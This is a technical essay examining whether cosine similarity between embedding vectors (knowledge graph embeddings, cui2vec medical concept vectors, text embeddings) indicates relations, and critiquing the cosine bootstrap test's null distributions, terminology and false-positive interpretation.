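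This kind of test hardly requires a model to represent direction, however. The model chooses among thousands of candidates for an open slot, and few of them are wrong only because the relation runs the other way. Sun and colleagues also cite a finding that almost 81 per cent of the FB15k test facts can be inferred from another fact linking the same two entities, in one direction or the other. Trouillon and colleagues built a small artificial test in which direction did matter, with 30 entities, one symmetric relation and one that never held both ways. DistMult predicted only the symmetric relation correctly. TransE also did badly, particularly on the one-way relation, so a model whose formula can represent direction may still fail to learn it.

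The more serious objection is that cui2vec has no parameters for relations, so examples from knowledge graph embeddings may not apply to it. However, embeddings trained on text can represent relations in similar ways. *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings* (2019) starts from PMI values and distinguishes three cases. In the first, similar words have similar vectors. In the second, words related in a particular respect have similar components in only part of the space. In the third, the difference between the two words' vectors is roughly the same for every pair in the relation, as in TransE. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) classes nearly all the relations in a revised version of FB15k under a generalised form of the third case.

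Only similarity requires the whole vectors to be close. But the later work also observes that relations usually involve a common theme, which tends to raise the cosine. The examples with a cosine of 0 show only what a model can do, so measurements are needed to find out how trained models behave. In some of the medical models that Chang and colleagues trained, one type of causal pair almost never had an unusually high cosine.

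### Do similar concepts end up close?

People who use knowledge graph embeddings to recommend products or to find new uses for drugs often assume that similar concepts have similar vectors. Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues tested this assumption in *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?* (2024), using eight methods on six knowledge graphs.

They counted two entities as similar if the graph contained many of the same statements about both. In their example, Bob and Julie both play the guitar but live in different cities and have different friends. The graph has five distinct statements about them, one of which applies to both, so their similarity is 0.2. A second version of the measure followed the graph one step further, so living in different cities in the same country also counted towards similarity.

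For every entity, Hubert and colleagues then compared two lists of nearest neighbours, one based on shared statements and one on cosines. At each position, they computed the share of entities the lists had in common up to that point, then averaged these shares, so identical lists score 1. For the lists A, B, C and B, A, D, the shares are 0, 1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.56.

For three of the graphs, the table shows the average overlap of the ten nearest neighbours by the simpler measure. TuckER is another knowledge graph embedding. RDF2Vec applies word2vec to paths through the graph, as if they were sentences.

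| | FB15k-237 | Codex-M | AIFB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuckER | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.712 |
| DistMult | 0.245 | 0.212 | 0.463 |
| TransE | 0.178 | 0.101 | 0.456 |
| RDF2Vec | 0.033 | 0.019 | 0.131 |

Results also varied within a single graph. In a graph drawn from the knowledge base YAGO, the overlap for TransE was 0.636 for Spanish municipalities but 0.325 for music playlists. A model's success at predicting missing facts did not reliably indicate that its neighbours would be similar. Hubert and colleagues call the correlation "moderate at best" in general.

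These numbers depend on how one defines similarity, and there's no agreed definition for entities in a graph. RDF2Vec did worst partly because it mixes similarity with relatedness. For example, it places the United States near Washington, D.C., although few statements in the graph apply to both. It might have scored higher under a different measure. The study also omitted ComplEx and RotatE because an ordinary cosine doesn't directly apply to complex vectors, though one can treat the real and imaginary parts as separate entries, as in the small examples above. Even with these limitations, the differences between the models are too large to ignore. A cosine should be better at detecting similarity than any other property, but whether it detects similarity depends on the model, the data and even the kind of entity.

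### When training leaves the cosine open

The discussion so far has treated the vectors as fixed. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved that some training methods don't determine the cosine, because many sets of vectors with different cosines are equally good solutions.

The three work at Netflix, and the models they study are of a kind common in recommender systems. A table X records which users chose which items. The model learns two further tables, A and B, such that XABᵀ approximates X. Each row of B is the vector of an item, each row of XA is the vector of a user, and the dot product of the two predicts the user's interest in the item. One common method minimises

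|X − XABᵀ|² + λ|ABᵀ|²

where |…|² is the sum of the squared entries of a table. The first term is the error. The second is a penalty that discourages large values, and the number λ sets its weight.

A and B appear here only as the product ABᵀ. Now take any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal. Multiplying vectors by D stretches or shrinks each axis by its own factor, and multiplying by D⁻¹ undoes this. If AD replaces A and BD⁻¹ replaces B, the product is

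(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

The error, the penalty and every prediction remain the same. But the item vectors have changed shape, and so have the angles between them.

Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0, and a user has the vector (3, 2). The predictions are 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1. Now double the first entry of every item and halve the first entry of every user. The items become (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the user becomes (1.5, 2), so the predictions are still 5 and 1. The cosine of the two items is now

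(2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (√5 × √5) = 3/5 = 0.6

Halving the items' first entries instead would have given a cosine of −0.6. In general, multiplying those entries by s gives (s² − 1) / (s² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1.

The order of neighbours can change too. Before the doubling, a third item at (0, 1) is closer to (1, 1) than (1, −1) is, with a cosine of 0.71. Afterwards its cosine is 0.45, and the item that started at (1, −1) is closer. Steck and colleagues show that in the extreme case where the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one permissible choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0.

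They also examined a second training method, which minimises

|X − XABᵀ|² + λ(|XA|² + |B|²)

This penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, so stretching one side and shrinking the other can now change the penalty. For instance, the entries 1 and 1 have the same product as 2 and ½, but their squares add up to 2 rather than 4.25. The solution can now vary only by rotating all the vectors together, which doesn't affect cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are also the best measure of similarity.

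To illustrate the proof, they simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and learned vectors with 50 entries. They plotted the cosines between all the items for three rescalings of the first method's solution and for the second method. They describe the plots as vastly different, even though they avoided extreme rescalings. They compared the plots only by eye, so the simulation doesn't measure how much worse one version would do in practice.

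Word embeddings have the same freedom. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) showed that linear transformations can leave the training objective unchanged while altering scores on tests that use cosines. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that in one such model these transformations leave even the co-occurrence probabilities unchanged. The singular value decomposition that Beam and colleagues used produces definite vectors only after one chooses how to divide its scaling factors between the target and neighbour vectors. Every division reproduces the table of PMI values equally well, so the cosines depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

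Steck and colleagues proved their result only for linear models but expected deep networks to have similar problems. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested two small image classifiers by transforming the vectors in one layer and adjusting the next layer to compensate. The classifications stayed the same, but the cosines changed by 0.13 on average in one network and by 0.05 in the other.

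The lists of the ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation had an average overlap of 0.72 in both networks. Cain reports that 28 per cent of the neighbours changed in one of them, but this overstates the effect. The overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, so 0.72 means that about eight of the ten stayed. Because Cain applied the transformations by hand, the experiment shows that the cosines could have been different but does not show that two ordinary training runs would disagree this much.

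The best reply to the rescaling argument is in Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026). If training keeps every vector at length 1, the axes generally can't be stretched arbitrarily, because stretching would change those lengths. Normalising only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed the vectors' directions. According to Bouhsine, many modern systems normalise during training, including CLIP for images and captions and sentence-transformers for text.

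Bouhsine's proof has a gap because it assumes that no stretching can keep all the vectors at length 1. Scaled to length 1, the two items from before are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying their first entries by 1.22 and their second entries by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). These still have length 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5. Adding a third item at (1, 0) rules out this stretching, because that item's length would become 1.22. The conclusion holds when enough items point in varied directions, as they normally do in real collections.

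So the rescaling argument applies to particular training methods. Steck and colleagues likewise blamed the freedom in the learned vectors rather than the cosine itself, and suggested training with the cosine as one remedy. But normalisation doesn't affect the other arguments against the cosine. TransE keeps its concept vectors at length 1, and pairs that fit a relation perfectly can still have any cosine from −1 to 1.

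### What a cosine can still tell us

When each concept has one vector, a cosine alone can't establish that a particular relation holds. For any cosine, one can find a pair with that cosine for which the relation holds and another for which it doesn't, such as the first pair reversed. The vectors may still encode the relation in some other way, and a high cosine may make the relation more likely.

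Bordes and colleagues nearly measured how well closeness alone can identify the right answer. Besides TransE, they tested a version called Unstructured, in which every relation vector is zero, so it ranks candidates by their distance from the given concept, whatever the relation. For vectors of length 1, ranking by ordinary (Euclidean) distance is the same as ranking by cosine, as Bouhsine also shows. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the right answer was among the top ten, after other correct candidates were removed.

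| | WordNet (18 relations) | FB15k (1,345 relations) |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 38.2 | 6.3 |
| TransE | 89.2 | 47.1 |

A random ranking of WordNet's 40,943 entities would succeed about 0.02 per cent of the time, so closeness alone helped a great deal. Adding the relation helped much more, and on FB15k, which has far more relations, it raised the success rate more than sevenfold.

For texts too, the order of cosines is informative, but a single value is hard to interpret. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared embedding models on the same sentence pairs, which people had rated for similarity. A cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human rating of 0.763 with one model and only 0.189 with another, because models crowd their vectors together to different degrees. Judging whether a cosine is high therefore requires comparing it with the cosines of other pairs in the same embedding.

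## How a null distribution turns a cosine into a test

The simplest comparison is with vectors that point in random directions. In a space with m dimensions, the squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so if every direction is equally likely, each squared entry averages 1/m. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of the other vector, so it averages 0 and has a variance of 1/m. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search models, gives this result for 768 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.036. In the 500 dimensions of cui2vec, the standard deviation is 1/√500, or about 0.045, and only one random pair in 20 would have a cosine above 0.074.

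This standard is far too lenient because trained embeddings don't spread evenly in all directions. Under it, a cosine of 0.2 is more than four standard deviations above zero, which would be overwhelming evidence that something links the two concepts.

### Crowded embeddings

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, fed sentences to three language models and compared the vectors of randomly chosen words. In almost every layer of every model, the vectors lay in a narrow cone, and in the last layer of GPT-2 two random words had an average cosine close to 1. Embeddings that favour some directions like this are called anisotropic. If two uses of the same word have a cosine of 0.95, the model represents them almost identically when random pairs average 0, but when random pairs average 0.99, the two uses are less similar than an average random pair.

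Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the effect in 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 1.5% |
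| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |

A cosine of 0.5 is below average in BERT-base and far above it in all-MiniLM-L6.

The two columns measure different things, as E5-large shows. The average cosine is high when all the vectors share a component. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine equals the squared length of the average vector, so E5-large's average vector has a length of about 0.83. If every vector contains the same amount of the shared component, every cosine rises by the same amount and the order of the pairs doesn't change. Parupudi found that cosine similarity was about as good as any of 18 other measures on models like E5-large.

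A single dimension with much of the variance does more harm, because it dominates the dot product and makes differences in the other dimensions hard to detect. Nine of the models had more than 1 per cent of their variance in one dimension. When Parupudi removed the ten strongest directions from these nine, the average rank correlation between their cosines and the correct answers rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions had little effect.

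A threshold taken from random pairs corrects for a constant shift in the cosines. If a shared component adds 0.7 to every cosine, it also adds 0.7 to the threshold, so the same pairs pass. But the threshold doesn't change the order of the cosines, so it can't recover information that a dominant dimension has hidden.

All five models in the table compute vectors from whole sentences, whereas cui2vec stores one fixed vector per concept. Fixed word vectors can be anisotropic too. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) summarises work by Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath, who found that such vectors share a mean direction and a few strong directions that encode how frequent a word is rather than what it means. Subtracting the mean brings the average cosine of random pairs close to zero. According to *IsoScore* (2021), this happens no matter how unevenly the vectors are spread, so an average near zero doesn't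 prove that an embedding is isotropic.

### Common words and rare words

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained skip-gram, GloVe and FastText embeddings on the English Wikipedia. They sorted the words into bands by frequency and averaged the cosines of 500 random pairs for each combination of bands. Pairs of very frequent words had the highest average cosines with all three methods.

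To test whether frequent words have high cosines because they are closer in meaning, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia and retrained the embeddings. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no pair should have been closer than another. Pairs of frequent words still had high cosines. The dependence on frequency appeared in all 78 combinations of settings they tried, including those that add each word's target and neighbour vectors, as Beam and colleagues did. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in cui2vec, which uses a different factorisation method.

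In BERT the effect is reversed. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared BERT's vectors for the same word in pairs of sentences. The word had the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others, as when someone carries camping gear and sound carries over water. The more frequent the word was in BERT's training text, the lower the cosine between its two vectors. This held for both kinds of pair, and it persisted after controlling for the number of senses a word has. The cosine threshold that best separated the two kinds of pair was 0.8. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged that 54 per cent had the same meaning, but only 25 per cent had a cosine above the threshold.

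The two findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues found that the vectors of frequent words scatter more widely in BERT, which produces a new vector each time a word occurs. This can't happen in skip-gram because it has only one vector per word. A random pair is therefore a fair comparison only if it comes from the same embedding and, ideally, from concepts about as common as the pair being tested.

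### The test step by step

Beam and colleagues took their standard of comparison from the embedding itself. Their procedure, the cosine bootstrap test, works as follows:

1. Take a known pair, such as "jellyfish sting" and "Irukandji syndrome", and compute its cosine.
2. Look up the semantic type of each concept.
3. Draw one random concept of the cause's type and one of the result's type, and compute their cosine. Do this 10,000 times.
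4. Find the 95th percentile of these cosines, the value that only 500 of them exceed.
5. Count the known pair as detected if its cosine is higher than this value.
6. Repeat the procedure for every known pair and report the share detected.

The 10,000 cosines form the null distribution. In symbols, if the list contains n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and qᵢ is the 95th percentile for pair i, then

detection rate = (number of pairs with cos(xᵢ, yᵢ) > qᵢ) / n

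Suppose the 95th percentile for the jellyfish pair is 0.22. A cosine of 0.31 counts as a detection, as would 0.23 or 0.9, while 0.21 would count as a miss. The threshold is fairly precise. With 10,000 draws, the share of all possible random pairs above it will usually be between 4.6 and 5.4 per cent.

Beam and colleagues considered ranking instead. For example, one could sort all concepts by their cosine with "preterm infant" and check how near the top "bronchopulmonary dysplasia", a lung disease of premature babies, comes. Premature babies are also prone to an eye disease, retinopathy of prematurity. If the model ranked the eye disease first but the list of known relations omitted it, this correct result would lower the model's score. Medical databases have many such gaps, so this is a serious problem for ranking.

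Gaps in the list barely affect the bootstrap test, because a random draw will seldom hit a true relation, listed or not. But the test is much easier to pass than the ranking tests that Bordes and colleagues used, which required the right answer to be in the top ten. With 5,000 possible results, a cause of average closeness could have about 250 of them above the threshold, and the right answer would pass at any rank among those 250.

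### What cui2vec scored

The articles came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. The notes came from Stanford, and the claims came from an unnamed US insurer and cover 2008 to 2015. Only 16,299 of the 108,477 concepts, about 15 per cent, appear in more than one source.

Four of the five benchmarks use the bootstrap test, but with different null distributions:

- **Comorbidity.** The known pairs start from conditions such as autism, obesity and type 1 diabetes. The null pairs match the types of both concepts.
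- **Causation.** The known pairs come from three UMLS relations, "cause of", "causative agent" and "induces". The null pairs are meant to match the types of the cause and the result.
- **Drugs.** The known pairs come from a reference list of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The null pairs are random drugs and diseases.
- **Semantic type.** The known pairs share a type, and the null pairs don't.

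The fifth benchmark, the residents' ratings, needs no null distribution. Its score is the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosines.

The table gives the 500-dimension results for word2vec (SVD), Beam and colleagues' name for the method behind cui2vec. The first four columns of results are detection rates.

| Data | Causation | Comorbidity | Drugs | Semantic type | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
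| Claims | 0.54 | 0.50 | – | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Articles | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Clinical notes | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Combined (cui2vec) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Beam and colleagues also tried GloVe and a plain factorisation of the raw counts. On the combined data, GloVe detected a smaller share of the causal pairs (0.40) but a far larger share of the comorbid ones (0.80). The plain factorisation detected only 0.24 of the causal pairs.

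In the table, the detection rate for causes falls from 0.83 with articles alone to 0.46 with all the data combined, but the two rates come from different sets of pairs, so the drop doesn't by itself show that combining the data made detection worse. *R/benchmarks.R*, the file in the published software that runs the tests, skips any causal pair unless the embedding contains both concepts, and the combined embedding contains many concepts that the articles lack. The null distributions also differ, because the random pairs come from whichever concepts the embedding covers.

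Beam and colleagues' comparisons of cui2vec with three older embeddings show how much the detection rate depends on the choice of concepts. Each comparison used only the concepts that both embeddings covered. Cui2vec's vectors were the same throughout, but its causal detection rate was 0.55, 0.42 and 0.48 on the three sets of shared concepts. The fall from 0.83 to 0.46 could therefore reflect harder pairs, a different null distribution or worse vectors.

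The comparisons within each set are fairer. The older embeddings detected 0.25, 0.29 and 0.29 of the causal pairs, all less than cui2vec. But an embedding built from the claims of four million patients agreed better with the human ratings than cui2vec did (0.47 to 0.35), and one built from clinical notes detected more of the drug pairs (0.52 to 0.42).

### "Bootstrap" and "power"

Beam and colleagues had every vector, so they could in principle have computed the cosine of every pair of the right types. With 5,000 concepts of each type, that would be 25 million cosines. They drew 10,000 of them at random, which quickly approximates the full distribution. "Random-pair sampling" would describe this better than "bootstrap", which in statistics usually means drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, to see how much a result would vary from sample to sample.

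An ordinary bootstrap would instead estimate how precise the detection rate is. One would draw pairs with replacement from the list of known causal pairs until the new list was as long as the original, compute the rate, and repeat. With 100 independent pairs and a rate of 0.46, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. With 1,000 pairs it would be about 3. Causal pairs often share a concept, so they aren't independent and the real margin is wider. Beam and colleagues' tables give no margins, so small differences between methods are hard to judge.

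Random-pair sampling is not a permutation test either. *Statistically significant detection of semantic shifts using contextual word embeddings* (2021) uses a permutation test to find words whose meaning changed between two periods. It averages a word's vectors in each period and computes the cosine distance between the averages. It then repeatedly reassigns the occurrences to the two periods at random and counts how often the resulting distance is at least as large as the real one. If the word's use hasn't changed, the period labels are arbitrary, so shuffling them should make no difference. Random-pair sampling lacks this justification because "jellyfish sting" and "Irukandji syndrome" might differ from a random pair in many respects even if neither caused the other.

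"Power" is closer to its usual meaning, but still misleading. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. The detection rate would estimate the average probability that a causal pair passes if the listed pairs were a random sample of all causal pairs, but they are the pairs that the compilers of medical vocabularies chose to record and that the embedding happens to cover. "Sensitivity at one threshold" is more accurate. In medicine, sensitivity is the share of sick people whom a test identifies, and doctors consider it alongside how many healthy people the test flags.

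The terminology has caused trouble. *Snomed2Vec* (Agarwal, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) adopted the procedure and reported "statistical power" values as low as −0.32, though neither a probability nor a share can be negative.

### What a detection supports

The procedure tests the hypothesis that a pair's cosine is typical of random pairs of the same semantic types. This is narrower than "the null of no relationship", which Beam and colleagues describe a detection as rejecting. If the cosine lies above the 95th percentile, the two concepts are closer in this embedding than about 95 per cent of such pairs.

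Matching the types rules out one explanation for a high cosine, which is that pairs of those types tend to score high anyway. Suppose that two random diseases have an average cosine of 0.3 in some embedding, while a random drug and a random disease average 0.1. With a single threshold for all pairs, two diseases would pass more easily than a drug and a disease. Separate null distributions remove this advantage, because they compare the cosine of a drug and a disease only with those of random drug-disease pairs.

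But the types are very broad. "Disease or syndrome" includes influenza, glaucoma and heart failure, so two random members will usually belong to different branches of medicine. A pair from the same branch is likely to have a higher cosine than a random pair, even if neither disease causes the other. Similarly, abciximab is likely to be closer to myocardial ischemia than a random drug is to a random disease, because both concern the heart. A heart drug that was dangerous for people with myocardial ischemia could pass the test for the same reason.

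The choice of null pairs also determines what the semantic-type benchmark shows. Each null pair in this benchmark joins a concept of the tested type with one of a different type, so a detection means, for example, that two antibiotics are closer than an antibiotic and a random concept of another type usually are. The causation benchmark uses different null pairs, so rates of 0.53 on semantic type and 0.46 on causation don't show that cui2vec captures types better than causes.

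### How listed causes enter the null distribution

The published software doesn't quite follow the description in the article. For each causal pair, *R/benchmarks.R* builds one pool from every concept of the cause's type, as it should, but the pool for the result contains every cause in the list as well as every concept of the result's type. *bootstrap_samples* (2019), the help page of the sampling function, confirms that the function takes two such pools and returns the null scores.

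For a bacterium that causes a disease, the null pairs should each consist of a bacterium and a disease. But the list of known causes contains other bacteria, so some draws will pair one bacterium with another. If the embedding places bacteria close together, these draws will have high cosines and raise the threshold.

The effect can be large even if such draws are a small minority. Suppose that the proper null pairs have a mean cosine of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that pairs of the same type have a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, both normally distributed. Without any same-type pairs, the threshold at the 95th percentile is 0.13. Now suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 draws are same-type pairs. Almost all of them have higher cosines than any of the other 9,000. The threshold is the value that 500 draws exceed, and those 500 are the upper half of the same-type pairs,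 so it rises to about 0.5.

| Share of null draws that are same-type pairs | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.13 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 4% | 0.17 |
| 6% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.50 |

The threshold changes little until the share reaches 5 per cent, then rises sharply. If a bacterium and its disease had a cosine of 0.3, they would be closer than almost every random pair of bacterium and disease, yet they would fail the test in the last two rows.

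The number of such draws depends on the lengths of the lists. If the result's type has 9,000 concepts and the list adds 1,000 causes of another type, one draw in ten takes its "result" from the added causes. The added causes matter most when they have the same type as the cause being tested. When a disease causes another disease of the same type, most of the listed causes are already in the pool, so adding them changes little. The error therefore works mainly against relations that join different types.

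The causal test's addition to the second pool is probably a leftover, since that test computes the cosine directly and doesn't need it. The comorbidity test adds only the condition being tested, and must do so because its next step looks the condition up in that pool. The drug test adds nothing. If Beam and colleagues' published figures came from this version of the software, their causal detection rates may be too low for some relations and aren't directly comparable with the drug results.

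The software also computes a separate rate for each of the three causal relations, which have separate data files (*Files in beamandrew/cui2vec*, 2019). The article reports only one figure for all causes, so it doesn't show whether cui2vec did equally well on each relation.

### Other null distributions

Whether a cosine is unusual depends on the null distribution it is compared with. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) demonstrates this for the overall shape of an embedding. Quigley measured, among other properties, how much the neighbourhoods of nearby words overlap. They overlapped more in skip-gram embeddings than in random vectors with the same mean and covariance. When Quigley trained the model on shuffled text, as Valentini and colleagues had done, 91 per cent of the excess remained, so most of it could arise without any information about which words belong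 together.

The number of dimensions the vectors use around each word also passed both comparisons. Quigley estimated it at 26 to 27 for two widely used sets of embeddings and 61 to 71 for the matching random vectors. Models trained on shuffled text showed at most 13 per cent of the difference found in models trained on intact text, which suggests that most of the difference depends on which words occur together.

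For causal pairs, there are at least three alternatives to Beam and colleagues' null distribution.

**Shuffled partners.** One could keep the listed causes and results but pair them at random, so that "jellyfish sting" might go with "influenza" and "influenza virus" with "Irukandji syndrome". If the average cosine of the true pairs is higher than in nearly all the shuffled lists, the pairing matters. Every concept appears as often in a shuffled list as in the true one, so it doesn't help a model if the listed concepts are simply common, or close to everything. The p-value is

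p = (r + 1) / (R + 1)

where R is the number of shuffled lists and r is the number that score at least as high as the true list. With 1,000 shuffles the smallest possible value is about 0.001.

Shuffling can also preserve other properties. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026), for instance, tests whether words of the same category have similar vectors, and shuffles the category labels only among words of similar length. A test of cause-and-result pairs would shuffle results only within their semantic type. Otherwise a true pair might have a higher cosine than the shuffled pairs just because its semantic types are related. A short list allows few such shuffles, and the test applies to the list as a whole rather than to each pair.

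To test "jellyfish sting" and "Irukandji syndrome", one could keep the head, "jellyfish sting", fixed and draw only the result at random. This helps with concepts that are close to almost everything. Suppose "fever" has an average cosine of 0.4 with diseases, while the threshold from random pairs is 0.3. Most diseases would then pass when paired with "fever", whether or not they had any special connection with it. A threshold based on the cosines of "fever" alone might be 0.55, and only diseases unusually close to "fever" would pass.

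Fixing the cause and drawing results at random is a milder form of ranking, since the true result only has to be among the closest 5 per cent of candidates. Beam and colleagues' objection to ranking has little force here, because 5 per cent of 5,000 candidates is 250 places, and a few true but unlisted results above the right one would make little difference. For most purposes, fixing the cause seems better than drawing both concepts at random. But the true result may still pass only because it is close to every concept, so one should also repeat the test with the result fixed and the cause drawn at random.

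One could match frequency by drawing random concepts that are about as common as those in the known pair, as Baroni and Lenci did for the random words in BLESS. Otherwise, too many unrelated pairs of common concepts could pass the test. Suppose that a fifth of all concepts are common, so that 4 per cent of random pairs consist of two common concepts. Let those pairs have an average cosine of 0.20 and all others 0.05, both with a standard deviation of 0.08. The 95th percentile of all random pairs is then about 0.20, so half of the unrelated pairs of common concepts would pass. Comparing common concepts only with each other would raise the threshold to 0.33, and one in 20 would pass.

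Whether cui2vec's scores benefit from this depends on how common the listed causes and results are. Influenza appears in medical records far more often than Irukandji syndrome. A stricter version would follow Valentini and colleagues and train a new embedding on shuffled data, which preserves the effects of both frequency and the training method. Outsiders can't do this for cui2vec because the insurance claims and notes aren't public, but anyone with the article collection could do it for the embedding that scored 0.83.

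The following table compares the four choices.

| Null pairs | What they hold constant | What can still make an unrelated pair pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random concepts of the same types | semantic types | common concepts, concepts close to everything |
| Shuffled partners, within types | the listed concepts and their types | a shared branch of medicine |
| Fixed head, random tail of the same type | the cause and the type of the result | a result close to everything |
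| Random concepts matched by type and frequency | types and frequency | a shared branch of medicine |

One can combine them, for instance by keeping the cause and drawing results of the same type and frequency. A high detection rate would then be better evidence that the listed pairs are associated. It still wouldn't show that the embedding distinguishes causes from other associations, because random draws of any of these kinds produce mostly unrelated pairs. It would be informative to compare "jellyfish sting" and "Irukandji syndrome" with "vinegar" and "Irukandji syndrome", but such a pair might never come up in 10,000 random draws.

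## What a 5 per cent false-positive tolerance does and does not limit

Beam and colleagues describe their detection rate as an estimate of the share of true relationships found "given a tolerance for a 5% false positive rate". The 5 per cent limits the share of random pairs that pass. It doesn't limit the share of detected pairs that are false, which can be higher than one in 20, or how often pairs with some other relation pass.

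| Quantity | Share of which pairs? | Effect of the 5 per cent tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate among random pairs | random pairs of matching types | holds it at about 5 per cent |
| False discovery rate | pairs that pass the test | sets no limit |
| False-positive rate among otherwise related pairs | pairs with a different relation, such as two kinds of hepatitis | sets no limit, and the benchmark doesn't measure it |

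### Random pairs

By construction, about 5 per cent of random pairs pass in any embedding, however bad. If every concept had a random vector, about 5 per cent of the listed causal pairs would pass too. The chance level for the detection rate is therefore 0.05, and cui2vec's 0.46 on causal pairs is about nine times that.

With 10,000 draws, this rate is already close to 5 per cent. A million draws would reduce its standard error, √(0.05 × 0.95 / n) for n draws, from 0.2 to 0.02 percentage points, but would provide no information about the other two quantities.

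### How many detections are false

Geneticists met this problem when they began to test thousands of genes at once. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, warn that people often confuse two rates. The false-positive rate is the share of truly null cases that pass a test, while the false discovery rate is the share of passing cases that are truly null. (Strictly, it is the expected value of that share.)

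Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate effects of some cause, of which 10 are real. At a detection rate of 0.46, about 5 of the real effects pass. About 50 of the other 990 candidates also pass, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The precision, the share of passing candidates that are real, is therefore only 8.5 per cent, and the rest of those that pass are false discoveries.

In general,

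precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α)

where π is the share of candidates that are true, d is the detection rate and α is the false-positive tolerance. With d = 0.46 and α = 0.05, the precision depends heavily on π:

| True pairs among the candidates | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |

A better embedding wouldn't solve the problem. Even if all 10 real effects passed, they would be 10 among about 60 detections.

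True links are usually rare. Sinha et al. (2018), in *Systematic Biases in Link Prediction*, put the share of linked pairs in large real networks below 0.001 per cent. At that level, a 5 per cent tolerance admits at least 5,000 false pairs for every true one.

The 108,477 concepts in cui2vec form 5.88 billion pairs, so a 5 per cent false-positive rate would let through about 294 million. By comparison, Chang and colleagues' whole SNOMED CT graph has a little over two million triples. Even if cui2vec contained two million causal pairs and all of them passed, they would make up less than 1 per cent of the detections.

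Beam and colleagues used the threshold to score a benchmark, not to search for new causes, but others use such thresholds to choose links. For example, the software package kgraph builds medical graphs from embeddings, and its default cut-off corresponds to 10 per cent false positives, according to R-universe's *Knowledge Graphs Constructions and Visualizations* (2024). The package's sample data contain vectors for 1,122 concepts from articles on mental health. Each concept has 1,121 possible partners, so at this cut-off it would have about 112 links on average even if the vectors were random.

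### Pairs that are related in another way

The calculations so far treat all non-causal pairs alike. In reality, some of them are much more likely to pass than others. Consider an invented set of 100,000 pairs of diseases, in which "siblings" are two varieties of the same disease, such as hepatitis A and hepatitis B:

| Kind of pair | Number | Share that passes | Number that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
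| Cause and effect | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Siblings | 1,800 | 80% | 1,440 |
| Unrelated | 98,000 | 3.5% | 3,400 |
| All | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |

The cosine bootstrap test would give this embedding a detection rate of 0.80 on causal pairs, far higher than cui2vec's. The false-positive rate among random pairs is 5 per cent, as intended. But sibling pairs pass as often as causal pairs, so the test does not distinguish between them.

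The random draws include siblings, but too few for the tolerance to limit how many siblings pass. Among 10,000 draws there would be about 180, and even if all of them passed, they would be less than half of the 500 pairs allowed above the threshold. If a kind of pair makes up a share s of the random pairs, at most 0.05 / s of that kind can pass. This limit is 50 per cent for a kind that makes up 10 per cent of random pairs, and there is no limit for a kind that makes up less than 5 per cent.

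*Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction* (Mattos, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in tests of models that predict missing links in networks. Its example is an artificial network of ten groups with 1,000 members each, in which 90 per cent of pairs within a group are linked and 10 per cent of pairs from different groups are. About 0.5 million pairs within groups and 40.5 million pairs from different groups are therefore unlinked, so a random sample of unlinked pairs consists almost entirely of pairs from different groups.

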